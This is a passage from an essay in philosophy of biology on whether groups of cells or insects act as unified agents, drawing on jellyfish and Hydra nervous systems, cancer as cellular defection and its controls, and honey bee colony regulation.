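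However, both responses are ways of stopping, and the sponge's is all-or-nothing. This roughly fits Christensen's argument, which implies that a group without a specialized regulator should manage only a few reliable states. The two animals are therefore evidence that some joint action is possible without a nervous system, but they don't show that a varied repertoire is.

### What "centre" means without a brain

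Arnellos and Moreno call the jellyfish's nervous system a regulatory centre and even a "self", but they also describe it as "an essentially distributed network, lacking centralized/hierarchical mechanisms of control". The two descriptions are compatible only if a centre is defined by its function rather than its location. That function is to bring together signals from all over the body, control the moving parts, and coordinate movement with digestion and growth. A distributed network can do this as long as it is a specialized system that reaches the whole body.

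Read this way, the requirement weakens one of their arguments against *Volvox*, its lack of a single starting point, because a jellyfish's stroke doesn't have one either. Many jellyfish have eight or more rhopalia, small organs on the rim that combine sensors with the nerve cells that set the swimming rhythm. Box jellyfish have four, one in each quarter of the body, and *Setting the Pace* notes that animals of this kind typically have several integrating centres where other animals have one brain. The jellyfish differs from the alga in that a pulse from one rhopalium can set off the whole bell, while a *Volvox* cell that detects light changes only the beating of its own flagella.

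The network may also be less diffuse than that admission suggests. Satterlie argues that most jellyfish do have a centralized nervous system, located in the rhopalia or in nerve rings around the rim, where sensory information comes together. In these animals the nerve net mainly distributes commands to the muscles. In most species with rhopalia but no nerve ring, removing the rhopalia stops swimming, although the muscles still respond to external stimulation.

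Engineers who want to steer jellyfish as ocean sensors have used this. *Increasing the Reliability and Versatility of Jellyfish Biohybrid Vehicles* reports that intact *Cassiopea andromeda* did not follow the rhythm of external electrical pulses, but animals without rhopalia followed it very closely. The simplest explanation is that the rhopalia normally set the rhythm and the rest of the system carries whatever rhythm it receives. But a second species followed the pulses with its rhopalia in place, so the strength of this control differs between species.

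Other jellyfish are less centralized. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* describes an 1882 experiment in which tiny pieces cut from hydrozoan jellyfish, the class that includes *Clytia*, kept swimming, while most pieces cut from jellyfish with rhopalia did not. Parts of a hydrozoan can carry out their share of a behaviour alone, and they combine to produce more complex behaviour in the whole animal. The animal can act as one even though much of its control is local.

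### Could distributed control be enough?

If an animal can act as a whole without a brain, there seems little reason to insist on a centre. The newest research on nerve nets adds to this objection. In *Revisiting nerve nets*, Jokura and Jékely (2026) argue that nerve nets are a lasting and often highly evolved way of coordinating a body, rather than primitive leftovers. One of their examples is *Hydra*, a freshwater polyp related to jellyfish. The net in the inner layer of one small *Hydra* has 20 nerve cells, each connected only to its immediate neighbours.

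This is good evidence against a single place that controls the rest of the body. It is much weaker evidence that self-organization is enough, because the 20 nerve cells are a separate population from the skin and muscle cells around them. They are also of at least five types, and Jokura and Jékely stress that most nerve nets have specific connections, not random ones. A regulator can be spread through the body, so "regulatory subsystem", a term that Arnellos and Moreno also use, fits their evidence better than "centre".

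Mann (2024), in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart*, offers a more radical alternative that requires no regulator and identifies the agent by its goals. On this account, a group of cells is an agent if the processes that control its members ultimately serve the survival of the whole, as when cells in a body die on cue for its benefit. Mann points out that much of what a body does, including local immune responses, happens without top-down control. A honey bee colony also counts as an agent, even though Mann regards its division of labour as self-organized.

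*Volvox* would probably qualify too, since its swimming cells leave no descendants and work for the sphere as a whole. But cells that each swim for the good of the group could still be acting separately. Arnellos and Moreno therefore seem right to ask where an action comes from, as well as whom it benefits, when deciding whether the group itself acts.

The four cases don't show how far self-organization can go, however. The swarm, the alga and the flytrap have few kinds of movement, and the jellyfish, which has a wide repertoire, is the only one with nerves. A group with a wide repertoire and no specialized regulator would be a better test of Christensen's argument. Insect colonies are an obvious candidate, since many researchers think they need no central control.

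### Does the body depend on its own actions?

The closure principle also requires that actions maintain the body. Arnellos and Moreno write that if an animal could not act, its nervous system would deteriorate, and then so would its whole body, including the cells, even if somebody fed it. They contrast this with *Volvox*, whose reproductive cells can grow and divide in isolation as long as they have light.

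*Hydra* can survive without nerve cells. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* (Hanson, 2023) reviews experiments, most of them from the late 1970s and after, in which researchers destroyed the stem cells that produce the animal's nerve cells. Several methods, including the drug colchicine and low doses of radiation, gave much the same results. After several weeks the animals had no nerve cells left, but when fed by hand they grew and budded, at first even faster than normal, and they could regenerate a missing head or foot.

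Their tentacles were short and irregular, their buds often failed to detach, and some animals had two heads. When researchers grafted on healthy tissue, stem cells migrated from it and the normal shape returned. The treatment also removes stinging cells, gland cells and reproductive cells, so the missing nerves may not have caused every abnormality. *Hydra* is also a polyp, and a swimming jellyfish may depend more on its nerves. Even so, the strong claim appears to be false for at least one close relative of the jellyfish.

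The nerveless *Hydra* needs people to feed it, so it would presumably starve in a pond. A normal animal's body therefore does depend on its actions, and its actions depend on its body. But the beating flagella of *Volvox* also move it into the light, bring in nutrients and carry away waste, so this dependence is not unique to animals with nerves, though it is stronger in the jellyfish. A clearer difference is that the jellyfish has a subsystem that selects among actions and the alga doesn't.

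### Acting as one without regulating development, and the reverse

The nerveless *Hydra* also shows that acting as one and regulating development are separate abilities. It has lost the system that coordinates its behaviour, but its remaining cells still form a head at one end and a foot at the other. A sea urchin embryo directs what its cells become before it has a working nervous system. The flytrap develops a complex body with many cell types, but its traps never act together.

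*Organizational requirements for multicellular autonomy*, the 2014 paper by Arnellos, Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo, bases second-order autonomy on development. A group could meet that standard without ever making an integrated movement. Arnellos and Moreno connect development and integrated movement in animals. A jellyfish can swim as it does only because its development reliably produces sheets of muscle with nerves in the right places. Its nervous system also affects development, since small proteins from nerve cells help trigger the change from larva to polyp.

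This makes regulated development a precondition for acting as one in animals, where the same process has to build both the members and the regulator. A group whose members develop separately may not need it, since the group could in principle meet the five conditions for second-order autonomy by directing its members' actions, provided it also produced and maintained whatever directs them.

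## Cancer: how animal bodies restrain cells that defect

In a healthy animal, most cells divide only when the body needs new ones. Cancer begins when that control fails and some cells keep dividing. These cells push into the surrounding tissue and may spread through the body until the animal dies, usually killing the cancer cells too. Such failures show which controls a healthy body depends on. They also raise the question of whether restraining such cells is part of the body's ordinary regulation or a separate job.

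### Five kinds of cooperation

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cancer as cheating among cells that otherwise cooperate. A cell cheats, in their sense, when it breaks a shared rule and gains an advantage in survival or reproduction over other cells. The word describes an effect and doesn't imply a strategy. They list five kinds of cooperation that a many-celled body needs, each of which cancer cells can break:

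| Kind of cooperation | Cells in a healthy body | Cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Divide when the tissue needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Controlled cell death | Destroy themselves when damaged or surplus | Survive |
| Division of labour | Mature into a specialized type | Stay immature or lose their specialization |
| Sharing of resources | Draw on a common supply | Attract new blood vessels and take more than their share |
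| Upkeep of the surroundings | Maintain the mesh of proteins around them | Break the mesh down, which lets them invade |

Aktipis and colleagues then looked for such failures in the seven groups that independently evolved complex bodies: animals, land plants, two groups of fungi, and the green, red and brown algae. Wherever they found cancer-like growths, some of the cells were disorganized or had failed to specialize. The growths seem to spread to distant parts of the body almost only in animals, perhaps because the cells of plants, fungi and algae have rigid walls.

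The survey is better evidence for abnormal growth throughout multicellular life than for cheating by cells. Aktipis and colleagues mostly infer cheating from descriptions of abnormal tissue, and few of those descriptions show that the abnormal cells benefited. Bacteria or insects also cause many of the growths found in plants.

*Volvox* is a useful case because its controls are simple. In some mutants, the small swimming cells enlarge and become reproductive cells, so they stop moving the organism and start producing offspring. The division of labour breaks down even though no signal between cells has failed, because the gene that normally blocks reproduction acts inside each swimming cell. Cells can therefore defect even in a group that never had a group-level regulator.

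### How a body limits defection

The first safeguard against defecting cells is that nearly every animal grows from a single fertilized egg, so its cells start out with almost identical genes. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but by keeping the animal alive it helps pass on copies of its genes through eggs or sperm.

Starting from one cell also makes selfish mutations less likely to persist across generations. A mutation that causes unchecked division in a skin cell disappears when the animal dies. If the mutation arises in an egg, every cell of the offspring inherits it, so the mutants have no cooperative cells to exploit and the offspring probably develops badly.

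Cellular slime moulds don't have the safeguard of starting from a single cell. They live as separate amoebae until food runs out, then gather into a body in which some cells form a dead stalk and others become spores. The amoebae may come from different lineages, so one lineage can supply more than its share of the spores and pass on the tendency to do so. Aktipis and colleagues point out that bacterial films also gather from separate cells and still cooperate on a large scale, so a single-cell start helps cooperation but isn't necessary for it.

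The near-identity doesn't last. Cells make copying errors when they divide, and an adult human has tens of trillions of cells, so the body also needs controls that work throughout life. One of them is inside the cell and depends on a protein called p53, made from the gene *TP53*:

1. In a healthy cell, a second protein, MDM2, marks p53 for destruction almost as fast as the cell makes it.
2. When the cell's DNA breaks, damage signals interfere with MDM2, and p53 builds up.
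3. p53 switches on genes that stop the cell from dividing, which gives it time to repair the damage.
4. If the damage is severe or lasts too long, p53 sets off apoptosis, in which the cell's own enzymes take it apart. Other cells then clear away the remains.

Many cells also stop dividing when their neighbours crowd them, a response called contact inhibition. This response is unusually sensitive in naked mole rats, and by the time of the 2015 survey more than 380 post-mortem examinations of laboratory animals had revealed no malignant tumours, although pathologists have since reported a few. Blind mole rats have a harsher response, in which cells release interferon, a substance that kills the cells around them.

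The layout of a tissue also helps restrain mutant cells. The intestine is lined with small pits called crypts, each with a few stem cells that produce the other cells. A mutant stem cell may take over its own crypt but has difficulty spreading to the next. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that this makes an otherwise unmanageable problem manageable by dividing it into many small ones.

Immune cells can remove defectors that get past these controls. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surfaces, and killer T cells destroy cells whose fragments are abnormal. Other immune cells attack cells that display too few fragments. This is policing in much the same sense as insect workers destroying each other's eggs. But inflammation, which is part of the immune response, often helps an established tumour grow.

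### What elephants do with extra copies of TP53

Elephants have about 20 extra copies of *TP53*, many of them incomplete. These copies are retrogenes, which cells made from the gene's RNA and inserted into the DNA.

*TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size* (Sulak et al., 2016) tested whether the extra copies affect how cells respond to DNA damage. The researchers took skin cells from African and Asian elephants and from three related animals without the extra copies: a hyrax, an aardvark and an armadillo. They gave the cells a gene that produces light when p53 is active, then damaged the cells' DNA with drugs or ultraviolet light. The elephant cells generally responded at lower doses. According to *How elephants beat cancer*, a commentary on the work, elephant cells needed the extra copies for their stronger self-destruction response, and adding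 them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive to damage.

An earlier comparison supports this. Damaged cells from elephants destroyed themselves more often than damaged cells from healthy people, and those from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome did so least often. People with the syndrome are born with one faulty copy of *TP53* and have a very high risk of cancer. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* cites this result and a study that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants.

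It is less clear how the extra copies work. *P53 at the start of the 21st century* describes a proposal that a retrogene's protein pairs with ordinary p53 and shields it from MDM2, giving the cell a reserve for when damage occurs. The later work on retrogene 9 found that its protein can trigger self-destruction at the mitochondria without switching on any genes. Both mechanisms could be real, since there are many retrogenes.

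Data on Asian elephants complicate the idea that elephants are nearly free of cancer. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which about 41% of Asian elephants had tumours, most of them benign. In the same studies, the share with malignant tumours ranged from 0.4% to 14.6%. The evidence from cell experiments that elephants have a sensitive p53 response is therefore stronger than the evidence from animal counts that they are exceptionally resistant to cancer.

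### Do larger animals get more cancer?

The interest in elephants comes from a puzzle that the epidemiologist Richard Peto raised in 1977. Suppose a body has N cells, each cell lineage goes through d divisions, and a cell turns cancerous after k particular mutations, each with a small probability u per division. The expected number of cancerous cells is then roughly:

N × (u × d)ᵏ

In Peto's example, humans have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long. If cell divisions rise in proportion to lifespan and a cell needs k mutations to become cancerous, humans should produce 1,000 × 30ᵏ times as many cancerous cells as mice. That is 30,000 times as many for one mutation and 900,000 times as many for two. Humans don't have anywhere near that much more cancer than mice.

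Three analyses published in 2025 tested how cancer varies with body size across species, mostly using post-mortem records from zoos. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) used 16,049 records from 292 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Malignant tumours were more common in heavier species, but only after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy, because longer pregnancies were associated with less cancer. In the median species, 3.2% of animals had malignant tumours, according to AACR's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*.

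In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species from the same body of data with a different statistical model. Cancer rose with body size in all four groups, and they concluded that the paradox is false. But they found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly had less cancer than expected for their present size. They estimated that this history lowers the expected rate of malignancy by 56% in Asian elephants and by 12% in a fruit bat less than 1/30,000 of their size.

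Compton, who led the larger survey, and several colleagues replied that Butler's team had misread Peto, whose puzzle never assumed that size makes no difference. Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, arguing that a small increase can't refute an argument that predicts an enormous one. Compton and colleagues also object that the measure of past size change counts shrinking as well as growing, which makes the elephant estimate hard to interpret.

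Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets and got mixed results. Malignant tumours were more common in larger species in the largest mammal dataset on tumour rates, but not in birds or in a smaller set of 37 mammals. Deaths from cancer were slightly less common in larger species. When they shuffled the numbers of examined animals between species, the rise in malignancy was significant in 42 of 50 runs, and the fall in deaths was significant in 45 runs on one measure and 30 on another. Dujon and colleagues think the data can't settle whether larger species get more cancer, partly because zoo animals eat, exercise and die differently from wild ones.

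Much of the dispute is about what to call the result. Even the largest increases in these surveys are far smaller than the factor of thousands in Peto's example, so large, long-lived animals almost certainly have stronger controls per cell than small ones. Researchers don't yet know how much stronger these controls are, or whether p53 accounts for most of the difference in elephants.

### Mutated cells or disordered tissue?

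Peto's calculation assumes the somatic mutation theory, the mainstream view that cancer starts with mutations in a single cell. A cell acquires mutations that free it from the limits on division, its descendants multiply, and further mutations help them invade.

Sonnenschein and Soto (2020), in *Over a century of cancer research*, reject this in favour of their tissue organization field theory. They hold that all cells, in animals as in bacteria, multiply and move unless something stops them. On this account, the organization of the tissue normally stops them, cancer begins when that organization breaks down, and mutations are a by-product. Sonnenschein and Soto explain the stability of a healthy body by closure of constraints, so their theory is already close to the autonomy account.

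The best evidence in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) is an experiment on rat mammary glands. The gland has an epithelium, which lines its ducts, and a stroma, the supporting tissue around them. The researchers removed the epithelium from rats, then put epithelial cells back after exposing the cells, the remaining stroma, both or neither to a chemical that causes cancer. Tumours grew only where the stroma had been exposed. Exposed epithelial cells in unexposed stroma formed normal ducts.

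Healthy tissue can also restrain cells from a tumour. When experimenters injected liver cancer cells into a liver in bulk, a tumour formed. When they injected the same number into the spleen, the cells reached the liver one by one and joined its normal structure. Mutations are also common in tissue that never becomes cancerous. Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, often contains supposedly cancer-causing mutations, but only about 1% of cases progress to cancer. *Origin of cancer* (2026) raises similar puzzles, including childhood tumours with very few mutations, so the role of mutations in cancer is still disputed.

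These findings are evidence against the idea that a mutated cell is bound to become a tumour, but they don't show that mutations are irrelevant. The chemical in the rat experiment causes mutations, and it may have caused them in the stroma. In a similar experiment with radiation, the epithelial cells that became cancerous in damaged stroma already had a *TP53* mutation, which suggests that both the mutation and the damaged stroma mattered.

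Inherited cancers are a bigger problem for Sonnenschein and Soto. They reply that an inherited mutation is present in every cell and so disturbs the whole tissue, but the mutation is still a cause even if it acts through the tissue. The 2025 essay contains more concessions than the 2020 one. In it, Huang and colleagues allow that mutations can make it easier for a cell to enter an abnormal state. They also accept that some tumours escape a drug through a mutation in the protein it targets, which is ordinary natural selection among cells. The most plausible position is that mutations make defection more likely and the surrounding tissue strongly influences whether it happens.

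### Changing the voltage of tadpole cells

Experiments on tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* show that the surroundings that affect a cell can be far away from it. The experiments come from Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, which studies the voltage that every cell maintains across its membrane. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* reports that this voltage is about −60 millivolts in normal human breast cells and about −13 millivolts in breast cancer cells from patients.

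Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, gave tadpoles human cancer genes, including a mutant form of *KRAS*. The tadpoles developed tumour-like growths with too many cells, enlarged nuclei and little oxygen. The researchers then made the inside of cells elsewhere in the body more negative by adding ion channels to them. Significantly fewer tadpoles developed growths, even though they still had the cancer gene. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, the laboratory used light-sensitive channels and could both prevent growths and remove existing ones.

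In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) found that fewer tumours formed when they disrupted gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells. The effect was strongest when the disruption was far from the cells with the cancer gene. Signals from distant tissue can evidently promote a tumour as well as restrain one, so we can't assume that cancer cells have stopped communicating with the body or that restoring communication would cure them.

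A less negative voltage does not always lead to cancer. *The Bioelectric Code* notes that flatworms need it to regrow their heads, and that inducing it in cut worms produced extra heads but no tumours. The growths in the tadpoles began with a cancer gene, so these experiments only partly support the tissue view. They show that the state of the rest of the body affects what a mutation leads to.

### Is restraining defectors a separate job?

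According to the mutation account, defectors will appear by chance however well organized a tissue is, so a body needs ways to detect and remove them in addition to whatever directs its normal growth. Aktipis and colleagues accordingly call complex multicellularity "a highly sophisticated cheater detection and suppression system". According to the tissue account, a body needs no separate system, because the constraints that give a tissue its shape also keep its cells from multiplying.

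Some of the controls on defecting cells also serve ordinary development. Apoptosis removes damaged cells, but it also shapes the embryo and adjusts the numbers of different cell types. Contact inhibition also controls ordinary growth. Killer T cells are much closer to a dedicated police force. The elephant's extra copies of *TP53* suggest that evolution can strengthen one safeguard without rebuilding the rest of development.

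The test for second-order autonomy separates controls that the group produces from controls built into its members, a distinction that both accounts tend to miss. The group produces immune cells, signals between neighbours and the layout of a tissue, and the first two clearly adjust what cells do as conditions change. A damaged cell makes its own p53, so although the cell's self-destruction benefits the body, the control is built into the member, like the size rule in *Volvox*. The body's start from a single cell isn't regulation, because it doesn't respond to anything that happens later.

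Defecting cells are held in check partly because the body regulates them, and partly because cells restrain themselves and have little to gain from defecting. Any of these three factors might explain why an elephant has few tumours.

### Cancers that outlive the body

Most cancers die with the animal they arise in, so each new cancer has to evolve from the beginning. But a few spread from animal to animal as living cells. One dog tumour, passed on mainly during mating, descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread two separate cancers by biting each other.

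Soft-shell clams have another transmissible cancer, a cancer of the blood. Aktipis and colleagues report that it affects up to 95% of the clams in some populations in autumn and around 10% during the rest of the year. In 2015 Michael Metzger, Stephen Goff and colleagues showed that cases from distant parts of the North American coast belonged to one lineage of cells, which presumably travels through seawater.

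Transmissible cancers are rare partly because they need a route between bodies. In mammals they must also survive an immune system that normally rejects cells from other animals. The first transmissible cancer found in Tasmanian devils survives by displaying very few of the surface proteins that would identify it as foreign. Here the immune system's failure matters more than that of p53 or the tissue, because the cancer did not arise from the new host's own cells.

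A transmissible cancer can keep evolving long after its first host has died, and it might even evolve cooperation. Ordinary tumours attract blood vessels that supply many of their cells at once, and *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that selection between colonies of cancer cells could favour those whose members help each other. Selection can act on a transmissible cancer as a lineage, but nobody has shown that its cells jointly produce regulators that maintain the tumour as a whole, and the vessels that feed it belong to the host. For now, the dog tumour is better described as a population of single-celled parasites than as a new organism.

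## The honey bee colony: what regulates the workers

An insect colony looks much more like an organism than a travelling tumour does. A honey bee colony typically has tens of thousands of workers and one queen, who lays the eggs. The colony is eusocial, meaning that generations overlap, members share the care of the young, and most members do not reproduce. It has no brain beyond those of the individual bees. Whether the colony has second-order autonomy depends largely on what keeps enough bees at each job.

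### Wheeler's superorganism

The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) that an ant colony is literally an organism. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for getting food, producing offspring and protecting itself, and a colony does all three. The queen and the winged males and females correspond to the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and the workers to the rest of the body.

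A colony can also replace lost parts. If someone removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough fat reserves raises another brood. Replacement sometimes goes wrong, though. One ant species tolerates a beetle whose larvae eat the ants' larvae. Wheeler thought that the ants try to make up for the lost workers by turning their remaining queen larvae into workers, but do this too late and produce useless intermediates between queen and worker.

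Wheeler had no good explanation of what regulates all this. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck had suggested a "spirit of the hive". Hans Driesch, the embryologist who had shaken sea urchin embryos apart, believed that a non-physical agency called entelechy organizes living things. Wheeler wanted entelechy "spanked and sent back to the metaphysical house-hold".

Wheeler later called insect colonies superorganisms, and Boomsma and Gawne trace how the word's meaning has changed since in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (2018). They argue that Wheeler applied it to colonies with physically distinct queens and workers. This usage fell out of favour by the 1960s. In 1989 David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober revived the word for groups in which selection between groups outweighs selection within them, which makes a superorganism a unit of selection. A 2009 book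 by Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson uses it in three incompatible ways. Boomsma and Gawne would return to Wheeler's meaning, because they think distinct castes mark an evolutionary step that lineages don't reverse.

Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019), in *Revising the Superorganism*, object that the modern concept of the superorganism mostly covers evolution, whereas Wheeler was interested in the colony's physiology as well. Selection between colonies may explain why well-organized colonies exist, but not how a colony keeps enough nurses from one week to the next.

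### How a colony could organize itself

Most researchers think a honey bee colony regulates its workers without a separate regulator. Canciani and colleagues quote Hölldobler and Wilson's reasoning that a colony "lacks command and control by a still higher-level system" and "therefore must be self-organized". That inference is too quick, since a jellyfish has no brain either but still has a specialized regulator, its nerve net. However, well-studied mechanisms also support the self-organization view.

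The most popular is the response threshold, the level of a stimulus at which a worker starts on a task. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, use a standard version. Each task has a stimulus *s*, such as the colony's hunger in the case of foraging. With one type of worker, it changes from one time step to the next like this:

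s(t + 1) = s(t) + δ − α × n(t) / N

Here δ is the rate at which demand grows, α is how effectively a worker reduces it, *n* is the number of workers on the task and *N* is the size of the colony. An idle worker with threshold θ that encounters the stimulus takes up the task with probability

P = sᵏ / (sᵏ + θᵏ)

where *k* sets how sharply the worker switches from ignoring the stimulus to responding. Suppose that *k* is 2 and the stimulus is 10. A worker with a threshold of 5 then starts foraging with probability 0.8, and one with a threshold of 20 with probability 0.2. The first worker does most of the foraging, which keeps hunger low, so the second rarely joins in. If a bird eats the first worker, hunger builds up, and at a stimulus of 40 the second worker's probability also reaches 0.8. The colony gets both specialists and replacements, although nothing assigns the work.

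Differences in response thresholds are still the most widely proposed explanation of division of labour, according to Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025) in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*. They suggest that thresholds reflect vulnerability, so the workers worst affected by a problem respond to it first. To test this, they blew hot air into two honey bee hives and collected 42 bees that began fanning their wings to cool the nest and 41 that did not. The fanners died sooner in a water bath at 48 °C. Herman and colleagues call the result preliminary, partly because they knew the ages of only a few of the bees. If it is confirmed, a colony could control its temperature simply because its members differ in how well they tolerate heat.

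Even very similar workers can divide up a task. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly identical clonal raider ants differed in how much they defended the colony, probably because their response thresholds differed slightly. Division of labour was also stronger in larger colonies.

But thresholds don't explain everything. Ulrich and colleagues tracked 120 small colonies of the same ant, which has no queens and reproduces by cloning, so they could control each colony's make-up. Large and small workers behaved more differently when mixed than when kept apart. Mixing old and young workers had no such effect, and workers of two genotypes became more alike when mixed. The researchers could reproduce all three results only by letting the workers in their model differ in efficiency and the larvae differ in how much work they demand.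 The model is still self-organizing, but the larvae strongly influence what the adults do.

A second mechanism is stigmergy, in which traces of earlier work guide later work. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites build elaborate nests without a plan. A termite's chance of dropping a pellet of soil depends on what it finds at that spot, such as the shape of a growing pillar. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* notes that researchers still don't agree on the exact cue. The principle works in machines too. In 1999 Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish built robots that followed a few simple rules about when to pick up and put down frisbees, and within hours the robots had gathered most of the frisbees of one kind into a cluster.

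Feedback between members can also control how many of each kind a colony has, without any member keeping count. Many ants of the genus *Pheidole* have small workers and larger soldiers. The soldiers give off a pheromone, a chemical that affects other members of the species, which makes larvae less likely to become soldiers. A colony therefore produces fewer soldiers when it has too many and more when it has lost some, and the ratio returns to normal over a few generations of workers.

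### From nurse to forager

Canciani and colleagues accept that all these processes occur. Their claim is that in the honey bee, *Apis mellifera*, a higher level of organization regulates them. Their first example is the way workers change jobs as they age:

| Stage | Usual age in summer | Main work | Glands in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | about 2–11 days | Feeding larvae and the queen | Large, producing jelly |
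| Nest worker | about 11–18 days | Building comb, making honey | Medium, producing enzymes for honey |
| Forager | from about 18 days | Collecting nectar, pollen and water | Small and inactive |

Two substances inside each bee control this sequence. Vitellogenin, a protein that nurses need to make jelly, is high in young adults and suppresses juvenile hormone. As vitellogenin declines with age, juvenile hormone rises and lowers vitellogenin further. The hormone also switches the glands from making jelly to making enzymes and develops the flight muscles. Because each substance inhibits the other, a bee tends to move from one stage to the next instead of staying in between.

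This internal timer is adjustable. Workers exposed to the queen's pheromone start making juvenile hormone much later than workers without it, and three other signals also affect the timing:

| Signal | Source | Main target | Effect on development | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen pheromone | Queen | Nurses and nest workers | Slows it | Second-order |
| Brood ester | Older brood, by contact | Nurses | Slows it | Second-order |
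| E-β-ocimene | Young brood, through the air | Nest workers | Speeds it up | Second-order |
| Ethyl oleate | Foragers, while passing on nectar | Nest workers | Slows it | First-order |

In this analysis, first-order signals are tied to the workers' own development, as juvenile hormone and vitellogenin clearly are. Canciani and colleagues put ethyl oleate in the same class, even though it passes between bees, because a worker produces large amounts of it only after becoming a forager. More foragers produce more ethyl oleate, which limits the number of new foragers, much as *Pheidole* soldiers limit the number of new soldiers. The signal changes only after the colony gains or loses foragers.

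Second-order signals are dynamically decoupled from the workers' development. The queen and the brood do not pass through the adult workers' stages, and the queen is normally present whatever the mix of workers. Canciani and colleagues argue that their signals can therefore change what existing workers do without a change in the number of workers. They consider this control hierarchical, with the colony as a whole regulating its members.

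### A swarm with too few young workers

When a honey bee colony reproduces by swarming, the queen and a large share of the workers leave to start a new nest. The first new workers emerge there at least three weeks later. A worker that leaves at ten days old is near the usual end of nursing, and she will be over 30 days old by the time they emerge. If every bee kept to the usual timetable, the swarm would soon have many foragers and almost no workers to feed the larvae.

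Some of the older workers turn back into nurses instead, including bees that have already foraged. Their juvenile hormone falls and their shrunken glands regrow. Canciani and colleagues suggest the following explanation:

1. Queen pheromone and brood ester hold down juvenile hormone in the older workers.
2. With less juvenile hormone, vitellogenin rises and the glands become active again.
3. E-β-ocimene from the young brood pushes the other way, so not too many workers turn back.

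The reversal is well established, but the explanation is tentative. Canciani and colleagues write only that it "could be due to" second-order signals, and they cite no experiment that removed those signals from a swarm. The queen's pheromone was also present in the old nest, where the same bees went out foraging, so it can't by itself explain why they change after the move. The new nest has no brood ester at first, because the ester comes from older brood and eggs take three days to hatch. Something else, perhaps the shortage of nurses, seems to be needed to start the change.

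In a threshold model, unfed larvae would raise the stimulus for nursing until even older bees responded. But the standard model describes only how bees choose between tasks, and these bees' hormone levels also change and their glands regrow. A complete explanation probably needs both the unmet demand for nursing and the chemical signals.

### How the colony makes a queen

The second example is queen production. Any fertilized honey bee egg can become a queen or a worker. Nest workers build large cells for queens, which need the space to grow, and small ones for workers. Nurses feed larvae in queen cells royal jelly and pollen, and larvae in worker cells a mixture of jelly, honey and pollen. Royal jelly speeds up growth and alters chemical marks on the larva's DNA, which affect how active its genes are.

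Canciani and colleagues count both cell size and food as second-order signals because they come from adult workers rather than from the larva's own development. The colony normally has nurses and nest workers at all times, so it can produce either kind of cell and food when it needs to.

The two examples are connected. Signals from the queen and brood help keep some workers at the nursing stage, nurses make the royal jelly that turns a larva into a queen, and that queen produces queen pheromone. Each round of signals maintains the bees that send the next. Arnellos and colleagues found this recursion in the sea urchin embryo but not in the *Nostoc* filament. It is a strong reason to place the honey bee colony closer to the embryo than to the filament, however we classify any one signal.

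The common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*, produces queens more simply. Its workers have no age-based stages, and queen larvae get more of the same food that worker larvae eat. As the queen ages, a change in her pheromone leads workers to build large cells. They build these cells last and closest to the entrance, so returning foragers feed the larvae in them first and most often. By then the colony also has more and larger workers bringing in food. Canciani and colleagues regard the pheromone as a second-order signal but attribute the extra food to self-organization.

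Wasp and honey bee colonies respond differently when a queen dies. In the wasp colony, comb building stops, foraging nearly stops, and workers begin to lay eggs and eat other members of the colony. Honey bee workers raise a new queen by choosing young larvae from fertilized eggs, converting their cells into queen cells and feeding them royal jelly. Meanwhile, signals from the brood keep the foragers working.

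Canciani and colleagues conclude that control depends on the queen in the wasp but belongs to the whole colony in the honey bee. The honey bee colony is more robust, but this isn't much evidence of hierarchy, because we would also expect a self-organized system to survive the loss of one member. Their statement that workers build queen cells when the colony "requires" them also omits the cue that prompts individual workers to build. An obvious candidate is the fading of the dead queen's pheromone, and workers could simply start building when it falls below a threshold.

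### Is the decoupling test applied evenly?

The queen and the brood are themselves members of the colony, so one could object to the whole argument that there is no separate regulator. This objection is weak on its own, because nerve cells regulate an animal's body even though they are also cells. The workers feed the queen and the brood, so the colony maintains the sources of its own signals, as the test for second-order autonomy requires.

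A better objection is that brood signals also depend on numbers. The amount of brood ester depends on how much older brood there is, which depends partly on how many larvae the nurses can feed. If brood ester keeps more workers nursing, more larvae survive and the colony produces more brood ester. The brood also become workers within about three weeks. Canciani and colleagues treat the brood as outside the workers' schedule, but this is true only if the schedule starts at adulthood. They call the soldiers' pheromone in *Pheidole* coupled, even though it passes from adults to larvae, which are just as far apart in age as honey bee workers and brood.

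Ethyl oleate reflects how many foragers the colony has, whereas brood signals reflect how much work there is. A signal of need is useful because it can change before the number of workers does. But threshold models already include such signals, and in the model by Ulrich and colleagues the larvae can alter the demand.
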